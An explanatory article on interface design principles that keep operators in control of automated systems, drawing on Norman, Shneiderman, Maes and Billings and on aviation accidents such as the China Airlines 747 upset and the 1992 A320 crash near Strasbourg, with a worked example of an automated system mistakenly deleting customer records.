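# Interface design principles that keep operators in control of automated systems: feedback, error handling, reversibility and memory load

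## Operators, automated systems and the interface between them

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task with little moment-to-moment human control, such as an autopilot, a reactor's control system or a pump that delivers a drug at a set rate. AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks using software tools, are a recent addition. A person, called the operator, usually remains responsible for what the system does while it runs. The operator deals with the system almost entirely through an interface, which consists of displays, messages, alarms and controls. For example, someone who asks an AI agent to tidy a customer database sees only what the screen shows of the database.

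Designers have written principles for such interfaces since at least the 1980s. They mostly agree on what an interface has to do, but agree much less on what keeps an operator in control.

### From controlling by hand to supervising

Engineers describe the work of running almost anything as a control loop. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) explains that a system has a desired state, a means of adjusting the system toward that state, and a comparison of the actual state with the desired one, so that any remaining difference can be corrected. For example, a worker might use a steam valve to keep a tank at 80 degrees. If the thermometer reads 76, the worker opens the valve a quarter turn. If it then reads 83, the worker closes the valve an eighth of a turn, and keeps checking and adjusting throughout the shift.

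A worker who adjusts a tank's valve by hand is part of the control loop, which is where the phrase "in the loop" comes from. The work is tiring and requires constant attention, but it keeps the worker aware of the tank's state without anyone having to design for that, because the job is impossible otherwise. The worker also knows things that no gauge shows, such as that the valve has had to be opened a little further every hour since lunch.

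Once a thermostat is fitted, it does the comparing and correcting, while the worker sets the dial to 80 and watches. Operators in this position are, in Norman's words, "managers or supervisors rather than controllers". If the steam supply is slowly failing, the thermostat gradually opens the valve and the display still reads 80, until the valve is fully open and the temperature drops. An operator who no longer knows the current state of what the automation controls is out of the loop. Norman illustrates the change with an example from Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, in which paper-mill operators who once walked the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process, now sit above it in a soundproof glass control room.

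Engineers call the job of overseeing an automated system supervisory control. In *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, Sheridan and Nadler (2006) give the supervisor five duties: planning the action, teaching (that is, programming) the computer, monitoring the automation, intervening if it fails or meets something it cannot handle, and learning from experience. They trace the trouble with automation to the belief that it simply replaces people. A thermostat instead leaves the worker with a different job, which is in some ways harder because hours of monitoring give little practice at intervening.

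The operator still runs a control loop, but one level up. The desired state is now "the thermostat is keeping the tank as it should", the available actions are to change the setting or switch to manual, and the observed state is whatever the display shows. The machine runs an inner loop as fast as it can, while the operator runs an outer loop around it at human speed, entirely through the interface. A worker with a hand on the valve can make up for a poor gauge by feel, but a supervisor mostly cannot, so facts the display omits don't enter the outer loop.

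The amount of work left to the supervisor varies. Sheridan and Nadler reproduce a scale of automation that begins with a computer that gives no help. Higher up, the computer selects one way to do the task and carries it out only if the person approves. At successively higher levels, it allows the person a limited time to veto the action; acts and always informs the person afterwards; acts and informs the person only on request; and, at the top, acts without reference to the person. They add that no level guarantees safety. One product can offer several levels, such as an autopilot or an AI agent with settings that let it either ask before each command or run without asking.

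The same change is now reaching office work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes domain experts who move from doing a task to overseeing an AI system's output, such as a lecturer who used to mark student tests and now checks a program's marks.

### Oversight, feedback and kinds of error

Oversight is the operator's ability to understand, correct and stop the system in time to affect the outcome. A nurse has oversight of a pump if they can see that it is running at ten times the ordered rate and stop it before the dose does harm, but not if they find out from the next morning's log. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight somewhat more broadly, as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, which several people or whole organisations may share. But it also requires that people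 understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. If they are given responsibility without these means, their control is only an illusion.

Following an earlier analysis by Sterz and others, Faas and colleagues add two conditions: overseers must be in command of themselves (not exhausted, for example) and must want to do the job properly. These depend only partly on the interface, which can give operators knowledge and controls and make a dull job more or less bearable, but cannot ensure that they are rested.

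Feedback is what the interface shows about the effect of an action or the state of the system. For example, the message "Saved at 14:02" shows the effect of pressing the save button, and a fuel gauge shows the state of the system.

A slip is a correct intention carried out wrongly, whereas a mistake is a wrong intention. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, collected hundreds of slips, including one by a photographer who meant to switch off the camera's exposure meter but pressed the shutter instead. An operator who shuts a valve in the belief that the procedure calls for it, when the procedure calls for opening it, has made a mistake, even if the action itself was carried out as intended. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes the same distinction and recommends different remedies for each type of error. Slips happen to skilled people in familiar tasks, and training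 cannot eliminate them, but better design can make them rarer and less harmful. For mistakes, HSE puts training in good procedures first. It also warns that some errors are hard to classify as either.

Mode errors are a kind of slip that matters especially with automation. A person makes a mode error by taking an action that would be right in one mode of the machine while it is in another. Norman describes an experimental text editor with one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. A writer who typed "edit" in command mode, thinking the editor was in text mode, deleted the whole manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the deletion.

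Operators also need different feedback to detect slips and mistakes. Norman argues that to detect a slip, a person must notice a discrepancy between the intention and the act. The person already has the right intention in mind, so an interface that plainly shows the act lets them compare the two. With a mistake, the act matches the intention, so an accurate report of the act won't show that anything is wrong. Only information about the consequences, or about the facts the operator has got wrong, can reveal the mistake. Sheridan and Nadler similarly observe that people tend to catch their errors of action but not their errors of thought.

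Working memory, called short-term memory in older texts, holds the few items a person can keep in mind at once. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* lists limited capacity, and rapid forgetting of whatever a person stops attending to, among the features that all the main theories accept. A nurse who has to remember a patient's weight from one screen to enter it in the dosage form on the next may forget it if a colleague asks a question in between.

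### Five requirements

Lists of interface principles differ in length and wording, but five requirements recur. *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues, 2016) includes all five among its eight rules for software in general. Most of the five also appear in American railway law, in *Appendix E to Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations.

- Confirm every action: after each thing the operator does, the interface shows that the command arrived and what it changed.
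- Lead the operator through sequences: the interface divides a long task into steps, shows which step is open, and gives a clear signal when the whole sequence is complete, which designers call closure.
- Handle errors: the interface makes serious errors hard to commit and, when one happens anyway, states what went wrong and how to repair it.
- Allow reversal: the operator can undo an action, or a whole group of actions, and get back to where things stood before.
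- Limit memory load: whatever the operator needs for a decision is on the screen at the moment of deciding.

### Removing 400 customer records

Suppose an operator at a subscription business tells an automated system to remove the 400 expired customer records, meaning those of customers whose contracts have ended. The system instead sorts the records by the expiry date of each customer's payment card and selects the 400 with the earliest dates. Of these, 363 belong to former customers, but 37 belong to current subscribers who have paid another way since their cards expired.

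Each requirement gives the operator a chance to catch the error or repair it, at a different moment.

| Moment | Requirement | What the operator would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| The system has selected the records | Handle errors | A warning that 37 of the 400 have paid within the past month, and a block on going further until the operator has dealt with them |
| The operator reviews the selection | Limit memory load | The instruction and the rule the system applied, side by side: "contract ended" and "card expired" |
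| The operator is about to go on to deletion | Lead the operator through sequences | A separate step with its own status line: "400 selected, 0 removed" |
| The deletion is running | Confirm every action | Each name as it goes, with the date of the last payment, next to a stop button |
| The deletion is over | Allow reversal | A list of what went, a control that restores it, and the last date on which that control will work |

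The table omits the most obvious feedback, a count of removed records, because it would be useless here. The operator asked for 400 and the system found 400, so "400 records removed" would be accurate but would reassure the operator at the wrong time. A completion message would have the same problem. Shneiderman and colleagues describe the end of a sequence as the signal to drop contingency plans from one's mind, so "Task complete" would end the operator's checking while 37 subscribers were locked out.

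Google's published design rule *Criteria-based delete* covers nearly this situation. It applies to services that delete every record matching a filter. Unless the caller sets a parameter named "force", the service must delete nothing and return a count and a sample of the matching records. Google suggests a sample of about 100, large enough to catch obvious mistakes. It also advises most designers not to offer this kind of deletion, because deletion is generally irreversible and a filter makes it easy to delete a lot of data by accident.

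If the service draws 100 of the 400 records at random, the sample will include about nine of the 37 live ones, and the chance that it includes none is below one in 50,000. A rarer error is easier to miss. With three live records among the 400, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 300/400 × 299/399 × 298/398, or about 42 percent. Google also permits a service to return the first matches instead of a random draw, in which case the result depends on how the table is sorted. The rule requires only the names of the records, so if those names are customer numbers, the sample could list nine live customers and the operator would have no way to tell. The sample needs a second column with the contract status or the last payment.

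The cause of the error matters too. Suppose the system followed its instructions, but the operator had picked the card date from a menu while meaning to pick the contract date. The words "card expired" on the review screen would probably expose this slip. But if the operator believed that an expired card meant a departed customer, those words would look correct. The payment dates and the warning about 37 recent payments might still make the operator reconsider, because both give information about the customers and not just about the command.

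Unlike the other four, reversal does not detect anything. Someone still has to notice the loss, perhaps a subscriber who phones nine days later, and the restore control must still work then.

### Where the views divide

The principle "confirm every action" does not specify whether it means the operator's actions or the system's. When the early lists of design principles appeared, a person typically pressed a key and a program did one thing. An AI agent may take fifty actions in response to a one-sentence instruction, and an interface that confirms only the instruction leaves those actions unconfirmed.

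Shneiderman's rules express the view that a machine should act only when the operator tells it to. Norman's view allows the machine to act on its own, provided that it keeps reporting what it is doing. Three further views concern how to check a machine's actions: that a person should approve them beforehand, that effort is better spent on recovery afterwards, and that a second machine should examine them before they are carried out.

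Much of the dispute is about facts, including whether people who must approve actions notice the dangerous ones, how much feedback an operator can use, which actions can be reversed in practice, and what reversing them takes. Other questions are closer to choices about authority, such as whether a machine that detects trouble should block the operator, warn them or obey, and how much remembering and prompting it should do for them. Although these questions remain unsettled, laws and standards already set some requirements for the interfaces of some systems.

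## The view that the operator should command and the machine should answer

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued since the early 1980s that a computer should be a tool and that its user should start every action. The argument is that an operator who gives a command knows what they intended and can compare the result with it, while an operator watching a machine act on its own has to work out what it did, why, and whether anybody wanted it. The operator who gives the command can also fairly take responsibility for the outcome, because nothing happened that they didn't ask for.

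With this kind of tool, the operator at the subscription business would have picked "contract ended" from a list of fields, looked at the matching customers and pressed delete. The program could not have used the card date instead, though the operator could still have picked the wrong field.

Shneiderman (1997), in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, writes that when software changes its behaviour unexpectedly, people stop to see what has changed, then grow anxious because they can't predict the next change or put things back. He points to pilots who switch off automatic piloting devices as a sign that people avoid machines they can't predict, but gives no figures.

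### The eight rules and the reasons for them

Shneiderman first listed his rules in 1985 and has revised them in successive editions of his textbook. In the 2016 version, Shneiderman and colleagues cover the five requirements above (feedback, closure, errors, reversal and memory) and ask designers to be consistent, to serve both novices and experts, and to keep users in control.

Under the feedback rule, the system should confirm every action and give more detail the rarer and more consequential the action is. A typed letter only has to appear on the screen, but when an operator deletes a customer database, the system should give a full account of what was deleted. If both actions produced the same message, people would have little reason to read it carefully when it mattered.

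The rule on errors begins with prevention. For example, a menu greys out commands that don't apply, and a number field rejects letters. If an erroneous action gets through, it should leave the system unchanged, or the interface should explain how to restore it. Suppose an operator asks a database to delete every contract that ended before 31 February. If the program deletes nothing and points to the date, the operator only has to correct the date. If it deletes some contracts before rejecting the date, the operator also has to find out which ones.

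Reversibility lets people undo errors, and knowing that they can makes them less anxious and more willing to explore unfamiliar options. Shneiderman and colleagues allow the unit of reversal to be a single action, a data-entry task or a complete group of actions. If an operator deletes 400 records and wants 37 of them back, a system that can reverse only the whole group forces the operator to restore all 400 and delete 363 again. Restoring the records one at a time would take 37 steps.

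The control rule concerns experienced users, who want to feel in charge and resent surprises, tedious data entry and trouble getting the information they need. Dalhousie University's *Shneiderman's Eight Golden Rules of Dialogue Design* preserves an older wording, "Support internal locus of control", which uses a psychology term for people's belief that their own actions determine what happens to them. Both versions describe a feeling, and a person can feel in charge of a machine that is doing something else, so the rule is only useful for safety if the feeling is accurate.

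The memory rule helps make this view accurate. Shneiderman and colleagues base it on the rule of thumb that people can remember about seven chunks of information, and suggest, for instance, compacting a long form to fit on one display. This matters a great deal for an operator who is supposed to start every action, because it is hard to command a system well without seeing what it can be told to do.

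### Norman's slips and the Air Force's guidelines

Norman reached similar advice by a different method. In *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), he sorted slips into classes and asked which properties of a system encourage them. The table follows the summary in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, with a short explanation of each slip.

| Slip | What happens | What it suggests for design |
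|---|---|---|
| Mode error | The action suits a different mode from the one the machine is in | Better feedback about the machine's state |
| Description error | The person does the right thing to an object that resembles the intended one | A better arrangement of the system, for example controls that differ in shape |
| Capture error | A habitual sequence takes over from a rarer one that starts the same way | Command sequences that do not overlap |
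| Loss of activation | The person forgets the intention partway through | Reminders |

Norman also concluded that people will make errors whatever the design, so the system should be insensitive to them. This supports the rules on reversal and on leaving the state unchanged. He also identified causes of errors, which can help designers prevent them. For example, a designer who knows that capture errors come from overlapping sequences can look for overlaps before anyone makes the error. On feedback, Norman wanted the state of the system to be clearly available at all times, whereas Shneiderman called for a response to each action.

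Smith and Mosier compiled 944 guidelines, many with examples, exceptions and comments, in *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* (1986), which they wrote at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force. Their report came out a year after Shneiderman's first list, but it was the latest in a series that began in 1980, and it drew on an IBM report from 1975. The three sets of advice are therefore better seen as drawing on a common stock of ideas than as each developing from the one before.

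Smith and Mosier argue for user command more strictly than Shneiderman did. They say the computer should take only the actions the user has specified, and they apply this even to small conveniences. A program should wait until the person presses ENTER before demanding a correction or completing a half-typed command it recognises, because an interruption forces the person into a sequence that the designer chose. They consider such "smart shortcuts" perhaps the most frequent mistake in interface design, because the shortcuts help only a user with perfect memory.

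Smith and Mosier also acknowledge a weakness in one of their own remedies, the standard precaution of requiring a person to confirm a destructive command. They describe a well-known system that asked for confirmation every time someone overwrote a file, even to save a new version of the same document. Confirming became routine and no longer gave forgetful users significant protection.

They disagree with Shneiderman about what should happen when a person enters several commands at once and one contains an error. They think carrying out the commands up to the error will probably be best in most applications, provided the program does so consistently and notifies the user. Shneiderman prefers to leave the state unchanged, which would mean carrying out none of them. Either approach could work for editing a document, but when deleting records, a half-finished batch is harder to check than one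 that never started.

Under the guidelines, designers should clearly distinguish real operations from simulated ones. Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 shows why. According to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), the Federal Communications Commission criticised the alert software for using the same screens, wording and confirmation sequence for drills and real alerts, and for letting one employee both issue and confirm an alert. UXmatters classes the event as a mistake from the employee's perspective, so a clearer screen might not have prevented it, but the same design could easily have produced a slip.

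The employee's dismissal points to a difficulty with making responsibility the foundation of interface design, since an operator who starts every action is also the obvious person to blame for it. Norman discusses an operator's error on the Soviet Phobos space mission. The operator tracked down the error himself, but could take no part in the spacecraft's later operation. Nobody asked about the designers of the language and software. Norman objects that such blame prevents people from learning from the incident and leaves the error-prone design in place. Shneiderman's view can accommodate this objection only if the designer of a screen shares responsibility for the commands operators give on it.

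### Direct manipulation

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for a style of interface that builds several of these rules into the screen. The objects of interest and the available actions stay visible. People act on the objects by pointing, dragging or pressing labelled buttons, without learning a command language. Each operation is rapid, small and reversible, and its effect appears immediately, which in Shneiderman's systems meant within a tenth of a second.

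His laboratory's FilmFinder shows how this works. It displayed about 1,500 films as coloured rectangles on a chart, with the year along one axis and popularity along the other. As someone looking for a short film moved a slider, the longer films vanished. Moving the slider back restored them. When fewer than 25 films were left, their titles appeared. The program needed few error messages because a slider cannot be set to an impossible value, and the person had nothing to remember because the current settings were on the screen.

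*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two public debates. In them, Shneiderman demonstrated his team's plot of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases took much longer. Some of the points formed lines, which the team at first took for a bug. Clicking on them showed that they all came from one county, where the police had brought in a whole group on one day for narcotics possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern that people can see.

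The example is persuasive for inspecting data, where a wrong move does no harm because the slider only hides a film and doesn't delete it. But if the operation opens a valve or sends an email, a smooth slider doesn't make the result reversible. Direct manipulation also depends on fitting the relevant objects on a screen, and Pattie Maes challenged it on this point.

### The debate over software agents

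Maes, then at the MIT Media Laboratory, built what she called software agents, which learn a person's interests, take the initiative, adapt as those interests change and keep running while the person does something else. She argued that people would have to delegate because more sliders and buttons would not solve the problems that had arisen since the 1970s. On the computers of that decade, every file was where the user had put it. By 1997, people used computers to reach a network that others were constantly changing, most new users had no training, and the number of things they had to keep track of was growing.

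One of Maes's examples was Kasbah, a marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their owners. A seller could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, to accept no less than $9, and to hold out on price until near the end of two months. After that one instruction, the agent did all the bargaining. Maes compared this to leaving a car with a mechanic, where the owner gives up control of the details and saves a lot of time.

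She did not want agents to replace direct manipulation. People would still need good interfaces to do things themselves and to bypass the agent, and they had to be able to understand what it did and take back as much control as they wanted. Shneiderman welcomed these conditions and said that her slide on them might have been his own. But he complained that few agents let people monitor the agent's work or see what it had concluded about their preferences, and that describing agents as intelligent and autonomous encouraged the idea that the computer was responsible.

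An anecdote that Shneiderman added to the published version shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility, even when only a few photographs are at stake and everyone knows what went wrong. Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a kind of agent. During the debate a colleague took pictures with it, and almost all of them came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the stage. Shneiderman took part of the responsibility for not explaining the camera, and suggested that the photographer and the manufacturer might each share it too, the manufacturer for poor feedback.

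Shneiderman conceded that software may adapt "below the table", out of the user's sight, as long as the user can still predict what it will do. When someone saves a file, the computer decides where on the disk to put the pieces, but the file always comes back whole. Predictability is also a useful test for what to delegate to an AI agent. Letting the agent choose the order in which to delete 400 expired records passes the test, because any order gives the same result, but letting it decide what "expired" means fails, because that decision determines which customers lose their accounts.

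An audience member asked how their positions applied to cockpits and medical systems. Maes replied that she had deliberately worked on problems where errors would do little harm, because agents that were always right would be very hard to make. Shneiderman said that people in emergencies can do only what they have rehearsed and can predict, and that they will disengage an automatic system if they're unsure what it will do, even when it could have helped. Neither defended agents for high-stakes work, so the debate gives good reason to delegate the sale of a CD but little reason to delegate a deletion that nobody can undo.

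Maes was right that people would delegate much more, but Shneiderman's doubts about natural language have not held up. He told the audience that natural-language interaction had not been a success, but operators now routinely instruct AI agents in ordinary sentences. Smith and Mosier had also advised against unrestricted natural language, partly because it often confuses people talking to each other. That concern still applies, as the two readings of "expired customer records" show.

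### High automation together with high control

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a design can have both high automation and high human control. He criticises the scale of automation that Sheridan helped to create, because each step up in automation is also a step down in human control, and he proposes a separate scale for each.

A piano is rightly high on human control and low on automation, because the player wants to master it. An airbag is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. Shneiderman recommends high levels of both for complex tasks that designers understand poorly and that vary with their setting, such as surgery, where a robot can let the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs. He also cites modern cameras, whose owners appreciate the automation and still think of themselves as taking the picture.

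These examples show that automation need not reduce control, but they are less helpful in showing how to combine high automation with high control when the machine has to interpret a goal. The surgeon steers the robot continuously, so the automation refines a movement the surgeon has already chosen. Someone who gives an AI agent one sentence and receives fifty actions has steered only once, and would need to be able to inspect and redirect the work along the way to have high control. The agent's position on a two-dimensional chart does not show whether its interface allows that.

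The framework also departs from the older idea that the machine should simply answer commands. Shneiderman now warns of excessive human control as well as excessive automation. He approves of some controls that override the operator, such as ignition locks that keep a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, and train controls that prevent excessive speed on curves.

### What the rules rest on

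Shneiderman and colleagues acknowledge that the eight rules come from experience and that designers must validate and tune them for each domain. Smith and Mosier say much the same of their guidelines, and add that only some of the works they cite report systematic data. Michael Good applied recommendations of this kind to a text-processing system. In *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design*, he considered most of the available advice closer to folklore than to accepted engineering principles, but still found it very helpful.

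Some evidence supports this advice. Smith and Mosier cite a 1983 study by Keister and Gallaway, who improved a data-entry program with clearer error messages, more consistent wording, on-screen guidance and other changes. People then worked 25 percent faster and made 25 percent fewer errors. These gains were substantial, but they came from many changes at once, so the study does not show which ones mattered. Data entry is also very different from flying an aircraft.

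Designers also have to adapt general guidelines to each system. *Application of Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* (Smith and Mosier, 1985) reports a survey of people who had received an earlier set of guidelines. Respondents generally found the guidelines useful but had significant trouble applying them until they had translated them into rules for a specific system. For example, a drug pump designer told to "give major actions more feedback" still has to decide how large a change in dose counts as major, and only tests with nurses can show whether that decision was right.

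### When nobody has given a command

Most of this advice applies after the operator has acted, because feedback responds to that action and reversal undoes it. But some machines have to act without a command. Smith and Mosier allow a few exceptions to their rule of explicit command, such as an emergency warning that interrupts the operator or a sensor that updates stored data. These exceptions concern information and do not cover a machine that moves something in the physical world.

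Shneiderman accepts that airbags and pacemakers must act alone because a person has no time to intervene, but he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use. An airbag is a fairly easy case because it acts once and the driver does not have to work with it afterwards. MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, is a much harder one. It could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots while they were still flying, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The manual did not mention MCAS, and the pilots were not trained to switch to manual override.

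Shneiderman classes MCAS as excessive automation, which is fair, but this doesn't settle what the pilots' displays should show when designers have good reason to let software act by itself. Read literally, his rule on feedback required no message when MCAS acted, because the pilots had not done anything. Norman's 1983 lesson does cover this case, since it calls for the system's state to be clearly available regardless of who or what changed it.

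## The view that the machine should report what it is doing

If software can push an aircraft's nose down without a command, the pilots need to know what it is doing even when they haven't pressed anything. Norman made this the central argument of a paper on automation that he presented to the Royal Society in 1989 and published in 1990. He accepted that many problems in cockpits and control rooms had come with automation, but blamed the way designers had applied it. The equipment worked well in normal conditions but gave the crew almost no information about how it was doing so. When conditions went beyond what it could handle, the crew had to take over a situation they hadn't been following.

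Norman also explained that designers leave this feedback out because the automation itself doesn't need it. A device can hold an aircraft level without reporting to the crew, so its designer may see the reports as an extra. But the crew needs them because it has to handle the situations the device can't.

### Norman's three cases

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust tended to swing and roll the aircraft right, and the autopilot held it level by turning the control wheel left. According to Norman, the autopilot kept compensating until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had too little time to work out the cause. The 747 rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the captain regained control.

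Norman took his second case, a fuel leak, from a captain's report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer mentioned that the level in tank 3 was dropping, which was odd because he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, then noticed that the control wheel was cocked to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, leaving the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been correcting for the imbalance.

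Both autopilots moved the same control wheels the pilots used, so the information was in front of the crews, but nothing drew their attention to it.

The remaining case, which did not involve automation, was a commuter aircraft that crashed while landing on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer had called out that the approach was too low, and the captain had not replied. Neither was unusual, because the captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, often flew low and rarely replied. This time he was incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. Norman also cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew members needed between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

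Norman then proposes a thought experiment in which a captain hands the flying to either an autopilot or a first officer. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated both ways. But if fuel is leaking from one wing, Norman expects the first officer to say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", whereas the autopilot would correct without comment. The remark would help even if the first officer didn't know the cause, just as the second officer's puzzlement about the tanks helped. Norman concludes that missing feedback, not automation, puts crews out of the loop.

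### Testing the inference

The Cape Cod crash shows that a crew can lose track of an aircraft even when no automation is involved, but it doesn't rule out automation as a cause in the other two cases.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, also gives a different account of the 747 accident in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). According to the report, the crew knew the engine had failed, because the flight engineer told the captain, who ordered a restart. They also had more than three minutes between the engine losing thrust and the aircraft going out of control. On two earlier flights, crews had dealt with similar trouble in the same aircraft without incident.

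The captain missed the growing effort needed to keep the wings level. This autopilot could not use the rudder, and its other controls had about as much authority as turning the wheel 22 degrees. In the first minute and a half, the wheel stood 6 to 10 degrees to the left. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the wheel stood at 22.9 degrees and the aircraft had already rolled more than 45 degrees to the right.

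This supports Norman's main point. The captain knew that the engine had failed, but he also needed to know how little the autopilot had in reserve, and the NTSB agrees that the autopilot masked the coming loss of control. But the captain also missed plainer feedback from the attitude indicator, which showed the bank and was right next to the airspeed indicator he was fixated on. He might well have missed a gauge of the autopilot's effort in the same way.

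The NTSB named the captain's over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause, and thought he would probably have been more alert to the uneven forces if he had been flying by hand. Flying by hand gives the pilot that feedback without anyone having to design it in, as turning the steam valve did for the worker at the tank. An autopilot removes it, and Norman himself says designers see little need to restore it. Automation therefore seems to be part of the cause, even if better feedback is the right remedy.

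The thought experiment also assumes an ideal first officer. At Cape Cod the first officer did speak up, but he could infer nothing from the captain's failure to answer because silence was normal. An interface that shows nothing when all is well has the same weakness, since a blank screen may also mean the reporting has failed. Norman planned a formal experiment, but in this paper he describes only an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a 727 simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, although he had read the accident report. That is good evidence that the wheel was a poor signal, but it doesn't show that a spoken remark would have worked.

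### Mode error and the crash near Strasbourg

An operator can also lose track of a machine that is doing exactly what it was set to do, as happens in a mode error. David Woods and Nadine Sarter studied how airline pilots work with cockpit automation. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), they stress that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in each mode.

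On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It had been descending at about 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. The Commission of Investigation, in its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), could not establish the reason with certainty. One of the explanations it considered quite probable is a mode error, which would have developed like this:

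1. While preparing the approach, the captain converted the slope on the chart, 5.5 percent, into a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.
2. The autopilot accepted a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed. One button switched between these modes, but they shared a single knob for setting the value and a single window for showing it.
3. The controller was guiding the aircraft by compass headings, and the autopilot's heading mode came paired with vertical speed. Air Inter's procedure called for the angle mode before the turn towards the runway, but the captain may have put off the change to make the headings easier to follow.
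4. When the time came to descend, the captain forgot to change modes, or pressed an identical button nearby that switched the altitude display between feet and metres.
5. He set the knob for 3.3 degrees. In vertical speed mode, the same two digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, and the autopilot flew that.

The commission also considered it quite probable that the captain knew he was in vertical speed mode and set "33" mechanically, because he remembered the number from his briefing. That would be a slip but not a mode error. The commission judged a fault in the autopilot's controls not very probable.

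None of these explanations explains why the pilots did not notice the descent, which lasted just under a minute. The vertical speed indicator reached the end of its scale and turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. About 12 seconds later the captain noticed on the same screen that the airspeed was high and extended the airbrakes, but he did not react to the amber. The commission attributed this more to the crew's unfamiliarity with the indicator than to the indicator itself. The captain had flown only 162 hours on the A320, and neither pilot may ever have seen the amber warning.

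The layout made the error easy to make and hard to notice. The digits in the window were three times as large as the letters that identified the mode. Pilots learned to check every selection on the main flight display, but that display did not show the chosen descent value. It showed the mode, with a box around it for ten seconds after each change, but a pilot had to look almost straight at it to read it.

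The cockpit conversation also bears on Norman's thought experiment, because a talking partner can make things worse by talking about something other than what is going wrong. The co-pilot was speaking up, but mostly about the aircraft's sideways position relative to the approach path. Sixteen seconds before impact the captain said "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend", which may have been a first sign of worry about height. The co-pilot then called out their sideways position again, which the commission thinks probably drew the captain's attention back to it.

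The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) call for the main flight display to show the chosen rate or angle, and for the window to express it in unambiguous units. The commission acknowledged that the crew had cross-checked poorly, but did not think any amount of training could rule out another such lapse. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the window now shows "-3300" for this descent rate. This is a good fix for both probable errors, forgetting the mode and forgetting only the unit, because four digits don't look like 3.3.

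### Billings's requirements

Charles Billings, a physician who worked on aviation safety at NASA, set out requirements for what he called human-centred automation in 1991 guidelines and later in the book *Aviation Automation*. He reasoned that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for a safe flight, and that the other requirements follow from this. The table applies each requirement to the 747 and the A320.

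| Billings's requirement | What it would mean on the two flights |
|---|---|
| The pilot must be in command | Either captain can disconnect the autopilot at any moment, as both could |
| To be in command, the pilot must be involved | The 747's captain does part of the work of keeping the wings level, for instance by trimming the rudder |
| To be involved, the pilot must be informed | The A320's main display gives the chosen descent rate with its unit |
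| The pilot must be able to monitor the automation | The 747 shows how much of the autopilot's 22 degrees is left |
| The automation must be predictable | The same turn of the A320's knob always has the same effect |
| The automation must monitor the pilot | The A320 warns about a selection of 3,300 feet per minute so close to the ground |
| Each must know what the other intends | The A320 has a record of the planned 3.3-degree path and shows any departure from it |

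Like Shneiderman, Billings puts a person in command, but he expects the machine to do much of the flying, whether it waits for the pilot's consent or acts unless the pilot objects. His last requirement goes further than Norman's argument, which is mostly about the information the machine gives the crew. In vertical speed mode, the A320's autopilot acted on a number that had no link to the approach the captain had just described to the co-pilot.

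The requirements are hard to test. Both crews had plenty of information on their instruments, so a manufacturer could have argued that the crews were informed.

### Observable and directable automation

Woods and Sarter offer a stricter standard. They use the term "automation surprises" for moments, described to them by pilots, when the crew had to ask what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They argue that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew doesn't fully understand how the system works, and feedback is weak. Crews usually discovered the misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started descending, and seldom from the displays. The paper summarizes simulator studies, surveys and incident reports without giving rates, so it doesn't show how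 common these surprises are.

Woods and Sarter's remedy for weak feedback is observability, which they define by how much mental work a person must do to get meaning from the available data. The 747's wheel position and the small letters showing the A320's mode were available but not observable, because a busy pilot had to look for them and then work out what they implied. Woods and Sarter judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for or expecting. The amber indicator near Strasbourg failed this test, at least with that crew.

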